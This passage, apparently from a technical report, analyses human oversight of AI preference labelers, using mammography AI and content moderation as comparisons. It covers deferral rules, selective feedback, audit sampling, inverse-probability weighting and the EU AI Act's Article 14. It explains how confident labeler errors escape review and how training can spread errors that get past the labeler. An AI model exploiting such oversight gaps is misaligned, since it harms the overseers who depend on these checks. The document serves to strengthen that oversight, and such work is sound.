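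Developers can use local data to correct a deferral rule as well as a threshold. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested their mammography AI at an American screening center whose patients were not in its training data, its accuracy dropped. They then refitted CoDoC on several thousand local exams. At similar specificity, the combination of AI and radiologists reached a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the center's radiologists alone and 48.3% for the AI alone. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI's developer used 10,000 exams from each of two British centers just to choose the threshold, as it would before clinical use.

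A software update can have the same effect as a new machine. The Norwegian study compared two versions of the software used in MASAI. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update would therefore change which women get a second reader even if MASAI's rule stayed the same.

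### Escalation in content moderation

Online platforms can use a language model to decide whether a post breaks a rule and pass doubtful posts to human reviewers. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict when the first one is wrong, in *LLM Performance Predictors*. The first model answers with a single number: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if there isn't enough evidence, and 3 if the rule doesn't clearly cover the case. The second model combines the probabilities of these answers with the first model's stated confidence. The researchers left out signals from written reasoning because reasoning made the model overconfident, as Bai and colleagues had found with preference labels.

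On a set of English texts, the combination identified GPT-4o mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single signal. It gave almost no improvement for the larger GPT-4o (0.906 against 0.905). Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for one Gemini model the AUROC fell from 0.752 to 0.683.

Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, but these depend on an odd cost formula. In the test on English texts, GPT-4o mini made 150 errors. Leaving them all in place would cost $127, or about $0.85 each, and a review costs 0.64 times as much, or $0.54. The reported cost of the learned rule is $38, yet its 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The formula treats a caught error as income, equal to the harm avoided minus the review fee, when the harm avoided already shows up as a charge that no longer applies. Adding the cost of reviews to the cost of the remaining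 errors gives a different picture:

| GPT-4o mini on texts | Reviews | Reported cost | Reviews plus remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | $132 | about $220 |
| Learned rule | 148 | $38 | about $120 |

The right-hand column assumes that about 50 errors remain under either rule, as the reported figures imply. The learned rule is still far better than a threshold on one signal, but barely better than having no reviewers. By Chow's rule, a review that costs 0.64 times as much as an error is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%. For the same model, reviewing the videos cost more than it saved. For posts that could get somebody hurt, an error costs much more than $0.85, and the conclusion could easily reverse.

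The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. No reviewers took part, so the study shows that the errors are predictable but not that people would fix them.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has several AI agents judge each post and compares their reasons as well as their verdicts. Two agents might both vote to remove a post, one because of a slur and the other because of a threat, which a vote count would record as full agreement. Sorting posts by whether the agents' verdicts and reasons matched was better at identifying posts that divided human annotators than measuring only how much the agents disagreed. The method has not yet been compared with ordinary confidence-based routing using real reviewers.

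### What appeals reveal

People can appeal when a platform removes their posts, which gives platforms a source of error reports that hospitals lack. If a reviewer restores the post, the platform has found a wrongful removal without searching for it.

The resulting numbers are easy to misread. Suppose an AI removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and leaves up 5,000 posts that break the rules. Suppose also that 30% of people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, that 5% of people whose posts were correctly removed appeal, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The platform then receives 300 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones.

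| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts restored, as a share of appeals | 40% |
| Posts restored, as a share of removals | 3% |
| Removals that were actually wrong | 10% |

Neither figure the platform can observe is close to the true error rate, and both change with people's willingness to appeal. If the platform made the appeal form easier to find and twice as many people in each group used it, the share of removals it reversed would double to 6%, even though the AI was no worse.

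The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In this example, an error rate based on successful appeals would be 3%, while one based on a random sample of removals would be about 10%. Appeals are better for spotting a sudden change, such as when YouTube relied more heavily on automated removal in 2020, but the kinds of posts removed and the people affected may also have changed.

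The people who wrote the 5,000 posts that the AI wrongly left up have no reason to appeal. Other users may report some of these posts, and the Digital Services Act lets those users challenge a decision to leave a post up, but someone has to see the post and object to it first. In a private group where every member likes the post, that may never happen. Appeals therefore make a lax system look better than an overcautious one. A platform that adjusted its threshold to reduce successful appeals would remove fewer and fewer posts, and the appeals would not show when it was removing too few.

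### Which findings carry over to preference labels

Preference labeling differs from both fields in ways that affect how much a result is worth:

| | Breast screening | Content moderation | Preference labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the truth come out later? | Usually, within a few years | For some wrongful removals | Rarely |
| Do the cases stay similar? | Mostly, apart from new machines | Less so, as topics and tactics change | No, the policy changes them |
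| Does anything exploit the AI's errors? | No | Yes, some users | Yes, training |
| Do people agree on the right answer? | Mostly, since a biopsy can confirm cancer | Often not, even with written rules | Often not |

The method from the tuberculosis test also works for preference labeling. A developer needs a few hundred pairs with an AI label, a verdict from one reviewer and a majority verdict from other people, and can then fit the most flexible deferral rule based on the AI labeler's confidence score to those same pairs. If even this rule is hardly more accurate than the AI labeler, no rule based on that score is likely to help, and the reviewers' time is better spent elsewhere. An improvement is less informative, because a flexible rule can also fit noise.

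Developers also need to recheck the thresholds of preference labelers, probably more often than in mammography, because a policy update can come several times a week, whereas a new model of mammography machine arrives every few years. The London results are encouraging because the AI still ranked mammograms well and only the threshold had to change. Developers can't count on that with preference labelers, because training against the labeler can damage its ranking too.

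MASAI suggests an alternative to plain deferral: use fewer reviewers on pairs the AI labels confidently, but keep at least one. In the example of 10,000 pairs, three reviewers on every pair would cost $39,000 at $1.30 a label. Three on each of the 3,000 uncertain pairs and one on each of the other 7,000 would cost $20,800, a saving of 47%. Plain deferral would cost $11,700. The extra $9,100 pays for a human to review every label that would otherwise go into training unchecked. This is most attractive for pairs where a wrong label does serious harm.

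PRAIM's safety net is harder to adapt because it relies on a confident AI checking an answer that a person has already given. The AI defers pairs when it is unsure, so it would seldom confidently disagree with the person's label. The safety net suits datasets that people label first, where the AI could flag labels for a second look when it confidently disagrees.

The moderation studies also suggest a way to use disagreement about the standard. An AI labeler could report separately whether it lacks information and whether its instructions cover the case. A pair of responses about a drug combination would then go to a medical expert, while a pair that raises a question the instructions don't address would go to whoever writes the instructions. Bachar and colleagues found that such reports help predict errors, but they didn't test whether sending the two kinds of case to different people improves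 the results.

The very low miss rates in screening don't carry over to preference labeling. Screening found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, so a program that called every exam normal would agree with the final screening result 99.4% of the time. Because cancer is so rare, it is much easier to find a large group of exams that are almost all normal. With two responses in random order, always choosing the first would be right only half the time, so an AI labeler can do better than that only by judging the responses.

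Tumors also don't adapt to the software used to detect them. If an AI overlooks one rare kind of tumor, that kind stays rare, so the 20 cancers among 154,891 exams are a reasonable guide to the next 154,891. By contrast, errors that an AI labeler misses can become more common during training, as the model learns to repeat them. Content moderation is a closer comparison, since spammers also repeat whatever gets past the filter. But the two moderation studies used fixed collections of posts, so neither measured how well escalation works once people start evading it.

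## Whether people can still find the labeler's errors

A developer who uses an AI labeler learns about a confident error only if someone checks a label the system has already accepted, and plain deferral doesn't include such checks. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns about most of the cancers its screening missed.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Companies and laws often promise "meaningful" human oversight without explaining how to tell whether they have it. For preference labels, a workable definition is that people can detect the labeler's errors, judge pairs independently of it, have enough time to do so, and change what the policy learns from. A developer can test each condition:

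| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| People can detect the errors | Plant one kind of wrong label among the confident pairs and see whether anyone reports it |
| They judge independently | Compare their verdicts with and without the AI's verdict on the screen |
| They have enough time | Give some reviewers twice as long and see whether their accuracy rises |
| They can change what the policy learns from | See whether a bad result alters the labels or the threshold before the next training run |

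Plain deferral fails the detection test because a planted error with a high confidence score never reaches a reviewer. In the example of 10,000 pairs, 700 of the 1,900 wrong labels have confidence scores above the threshold. Reviewers as accurate as the less practiced workers in the study by Jain and colleagues would correct about 740 of the other 1,200, or 39% of all the labeler's errors.

Hiding the AI's label lets reviewers judge each pair independently. But the labeler's confidence score still determines which pairs they see, so they find only the mistakes on pairs where its confidence was low.

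Whether reviewers have enough time depends on staffing. The fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied gave about 25 verdicts an hour. At that pace, one verdict on each of the 3,000 deferred pairs would take 119 hours. Many reviewers have less time than they need. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the policy researcher Ben Green gives tight schedules and heavy caseloads as one reason human oversight of Google's Gmail spam protection doesn't always work.

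Reviewers also have limited power to change training. A reviewer's verdict replaces one label, but it doesn't move the threshold, rewrite the labeler's instructions or remove similar errors from the accepted labels. Reviewers who notice a pattern need a way to report it to someone who can make those changes.

### When a reviewer only lends approval

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies can do harm. People can't perform the oversight that the policies require, yet their presence creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

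The criticism fits plain deferral well. A developer could truthfully announce that people reviewed 30% of the labels and overturned 40% of those. These figures suggest strict supervision, but they would be the same even if half of the accepted labels were wrong.

Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval through a democratic public review. A private developer has no obvious counterpart to the public review, but it can provide evidence that its oversight works by measuring how many of the labeler's confident errors its reviewers find.

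EU law requires less. Under the AI Act's current rule on human oversight, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. The article does not specify how much time overseers must spend on each case. It explicitly requires independent judgment only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions for police and border control.

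*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that its duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. The fact-checking study supports the point about design, because many workers followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite an on-screen warning.

No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026,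 according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. A model that labels pairs for training a chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so developers can't rely on the law for a test of their oversight.

### Errors that leave no trace

The basic problem with plain deferral is that the system receives correct answers only for the cases it sends to people, which is called selective feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows that this can badly mislead a system that learns its deferral rule while running.

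A simple rule of this kind, which the researchers call greedy, estimates the AI labeler's accuracy at each confidence level from the reviews so far and accepts its answers at any level that looks accurate enough. Suppose the labeler is right on 60% of pairs at some level, but the first three reviews all confirm its verdicts, which happens 22% of the time. The rule then estimates its accuracy at 100% and stops sending pairs at that level to humans. Humans review no more of them, so the estimate never changes.

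The researchers ran the greedy rule 100 times with a small model and a set of mathematics problems. Across runs, it deferred 15% to 31% of the questions, and its regret, meaning its loss above that of the best possible policy, ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred less tended to have higher regret.

Their remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy. For a level where all n reviews so far have confirmed the AI, the estimate is

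lower bound = exp(−[log T + log log T] / n)

where T is the total number of cases. With 10,000 pairs, three confirmations give a lower bound of only 0.02. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule keeps deferring until it has 52 confirmations in a row, or more if some reviews find errors. On medical exam questions, this kind of caution cost far less than trusting the score. Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed.

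But the pessimistic rule also stops collecting expert labels at a confidence level once it starts accepting the AI's labels there. Its guarantee assumes that the AI's accuracy at each level stays fixed and that the experts are always right. Training can make a labeler less accurate at the same confidence score, and the pessimistic rule would miss that change, as the greedy rule would.

### What an audit sample can find

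An audit sample closes the gap. People check accepted labels drawn at random, whatever their confidence, without seeing the AI's verdicts. If a share p of the accepted labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs enough checks to bring this below 5%:

| Error rate among accepted labels | Random checks needed | Cost with three reviewers per pair |
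|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $113 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,166 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $11,681 |

If the error rate falls tenfold, reviewers need about ten times as many checks. These numbers also assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only 61.5% of errors, as individual workers did in the fact-checking study, they need 486 checks instead of 299 at an error rate of 1%.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose a reviewer wrongly disagrees with 5% of correct labels. In 299 checks at an error rate of 1%, the developer would get about three real errors and 15 false alarms. Taking the majority of three such reviewers would reduce the false alarms to about two, if their mistakes were independent. This is a good reason to use several reviewers per audited pair, even where one is enough for a deferred pair.

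People can find individual errors without knowing how common errors are. If the labeler's error rate is 10%, an audit of 300 pairs finds about 30 errors, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a rise to 20%.

### Rare errors of the same kind

Suppose 200 of the 7,000 accepted pairs involve a response that cites a study, and the labeler is wrong on 50 of them because it treats invented citations as real. A random audit of 300 pairs has an 11% chance of missing all 50 errors. On average it finds two, along with about 28 errors of other kinds, and a reviewer would have little reason to connect those two. If a blind spot affected only seven accepted pairs, the audit would miss all seven 74% of the time.

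Checking by topic works much better here. If people check 40 of the 200 pairs with citations, they find about ten errors, which shows that about a quarter of these labels are wrong. But this only works if the developer thinks to treat citations as a topic. Useful groups to check include subjects where mistakes do harm, response styles the newest policy has started to use, and kinds of pairs that were rare in the calibration set.

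Disagreement between two AI labelers can reveal problems nobody has thought of. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so when the labelers disagree, one of them must differ from the human majority. If they are equally accurate on those pairs, half of the human checks on them will find an error by the original labeler. Checking only disagreements misses the errors that both labelers make, which are common even among models from different companies.

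Responses with unusually high rewards are the best place to look for errors that training is about to spread. In the earlier best-of-64 example, only 1% of the policy's responses cited invented studies, but 47% of the labeler's favorites did. Someone who checks the favorites for five prompts therefore has a 96% chance of finding an invented study, although the policy must first write 320 responses. With randomly chosen responses, they would need to check 299 to have a 95% chance.

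None of these targeted checks can replace the random sample, because each depends on a guess about where the errors are.

### Estimating the error rate from unequal samples

Targeted checks find more errors than random ones, so simply counting the errors they find would make the labeler look worse than it is. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If a pair had a probability π of being checked, it counts as 1/π pairs:

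estimated wrong labels = sum of 1/π over all the wrong labels found

Suppose people check every deferred pair, 40 of the 200 accepted pairs with citations, and 260 of the other 6,800 accepted pairs:

| Group | Pairs | Checked | Weight | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Accepted, with citations | 200 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
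| Accepted, others | 6,800 | 260 | 26.2 | 25 | 654 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,300 | | 1,235 | 1,904 |

The estimated error rate is 19.0% over all pairs and 10.1% among accepted ones. Without the weights, the developer would conclude that the labeler is wrong 37% of the time. The 95% margin of error is about 240 labels, so the error rate among accepted pairs is probably between 6.6% and 13.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the last group, where each error found represents 26 labels.

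Under plain deferral, an accepted pair has no chance of being checked, so π is zero and the weight is undefined. The deferred pairs can't represent the accepted ones, no matter how many deferred pairs people review.

### Using AI labels without inheriting their bias

AI labels can make a human sample more informative even when the labeler is biased. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's response to the old one's. The AI labeler prefers the new policy in 62% of 10,000 pairs. People judge a random 300 of these pairs and prefer the new policy in 54%, while the labeler prefers it in 61% of the same 300. The labeler is 7 points too favorable on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

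This method is prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any sample size, without needing a model of the labeler's mistakes. A bad labeler can still make it imprecise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore gives a version with a weight λ on the AI's labels:

estimate = λ × (AI rate on the other pairs) + (human rate − λ × AI rate) on the checked pairs

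Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, while setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone.

How much this helps depends on how closely the labeler tracks people's choices. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preference labels 68% of the time. With the preference rates in the example, the 300 human labels would be worth about this many:

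| Agreement between AI and people | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 490 | 575 |
| 68% | 234 | 343 |

At 68% agreement, giving the AI's labels full weight is worse than ignoring them, and even at the best weight they are worth only 43 additional human labels.

The same method can estimate the labeler's error rate, using its confidence scores as predictions. If the scores imply that 10% of accepted labels are wrong but a random audit finds 20%, the estimate rises by the difference, to 20%. The audit thus corrects for the labeler's overconfidence.

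The human labels have to come from the pairs the developer wants to know about. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with poor judges, because each model had its own human labels.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with inverse-probability weights. It covers websites where visitors vote on pairs of models and the site chooses which models to compare next. Human votes are scarce even on these sites. In October 2026, the statistical range for the top model's rank on one site's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29. The combined method uses AI predictions to narrow such ranges, and it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic tests.

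Sargent and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect AI judge, the site needs some random sampling to get reliable estimates at the usual rate of precision. A better judge reduces the amount needed. Their theorem concerns rankings of models, but the reason also applies to accepted labels, because finding the AI's errors requires comparing its predictions with human verdicts.

Prediction-powered inference corrects averages, however, and training uses individual labels. A developer can learn that 700 accepted labels are wrong without knowing which ones.

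### When reviewers can't keep up

A fixed threshold assumes that someone is always free to review the next case. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferred cases wait in a queue, and each one adds a review fee and a cost for every round that it or the cases behind it spend waiting. The best policy defers when

P(AI right) < 1 − (review fee + added waiting cost) / cost of an error

The waiting cost grows with the queue, so the threshold drops as the queue gets longer. In one simulation, an error cost 2 and a review cost 0.25, which gives a threshold of 0.875 when nobody has to wait:

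| Chance that the expert finishes a case in a round | Average threshold | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 99.4% |
| 60% | 0.66 | 90.7% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 77.1% |

In a separate test with a 20% chance of finishing a case, rules that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time.

The experts in these simulations never make mistakes, so accuracy falls only because they see fewer cases. Real reviewers might also rush. Suppose a team has 60 hours, enough to review 1,500 pairs at the fact-checkers' pace, and its reviewers are right 80% of the time at that pace. If they judged all 3,000 deferred pairs twice as fast and their accuracy fell to 70%, they would add 300 correct labels. If they judged only the 1,500 least certain pairs at the normal pace, they would add 450. In this example, lowering the threshold is better than rushing reviewers, but the drop to 70% is hypothetical,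 and a developer would have to measure the real one.

Lowering the threshold also carries a risk. When a new policy writes unfamiliar responses, the labeler may be unsure about more of them. The queue then grows, the threshold drops, and the system accepts labels it would previously have deferred, just when the labeler most needs checking. Audits therefore need reserved hours, however long the queue gets.

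Delay also weakens people's power to change training. If reviews take a week and the policy changes every day, training must either pause until the reviews are done or use AI labels that reviewers later overturn.

### A budget for 10,000 pairs

Plain deferral with one reviewer per pair uses 3,000 human labels, which cost $3,900 at $1.30 each. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, it reduces the number of wrong labels from 1,900 to 1,300. The same money could instead pay for this:

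| Use | Pairs | Reviewers per pair | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 | $2,340 |
| Random audit | 200 | 3 | 600 | $780 |
| Targeted audit | 100 | 3 | 300 | $390 |
| Reserve for recalibration | 100 | 3 | 300 | $390 |
| Total | 2,200 | | 3,000 | $3,900 |

**Deferral** still gets the largest share because it corrects the most labels. Reviewers judge all 1,500 pairs with a confidence score of 0.50, where each review adds 0.30 correct labels on average. They also judge 300 of the 1,500 pairs with a score of 0.70, where each review adds only 0.10. Because those 300 are drawn at random, they can represent all 1,500 if each is given a weight of 5. The other 1,200 pairs keep their AI labels, which leaves 120 more wrong labels than plain deferral would, but the random audit corrects about 20 elsewhere. The audits and the reserve therefore add about 100 wrong labels,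 or 1% of the training set.

**The random audit** tests whether the error rate among accepted labels is still below a 15% limit. With 200 pairs and a 10% risk of wrongly passing a labeler whose error rate is at that limit, the binomial test allows up to 23 errors. A labeler that is still wrong on 10% of accepted pairs passes about 80% of the time, while one whose error rate has doubled to 20% passes less than 1% of the time.

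**The targeted audit** is meant to find new blind spots. A reasonable division is 40 pairs from risky topics, 30 on which a second labeler disagrees, and 30 in which the chosen response has an unusually high reward. The developer should change the topics with each batch, since a fixed list would keep leaving the same gaps.

If the random audit fails, the developer can use the reserve to test a higher threshold. About half of the 200 audited pairs have a score of 0.95, so adding 100 more with that score gives the developer about 200, enough to run the same test. If the audit passes, reviewers can use the reserve to judge 300 more of the deferred pairs with a score of 0.70.

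The developer should decide before the audit what happens if the labeler fails it. For example, the rule could be that a 24th error keeps the whole batch out of training until a higher threshold passes the audit. Without such a rule, a team under pressure to finish a training run could note the failure and train on the batch anyway.

These proportions suit a small batch, because the precision of a random audit depends almost entirely on how many pairs people check, not on the size of the batch. With 100,000 pairs and a human budget ten times as large, the same two audits would take 3% of the budget instead of 30%.
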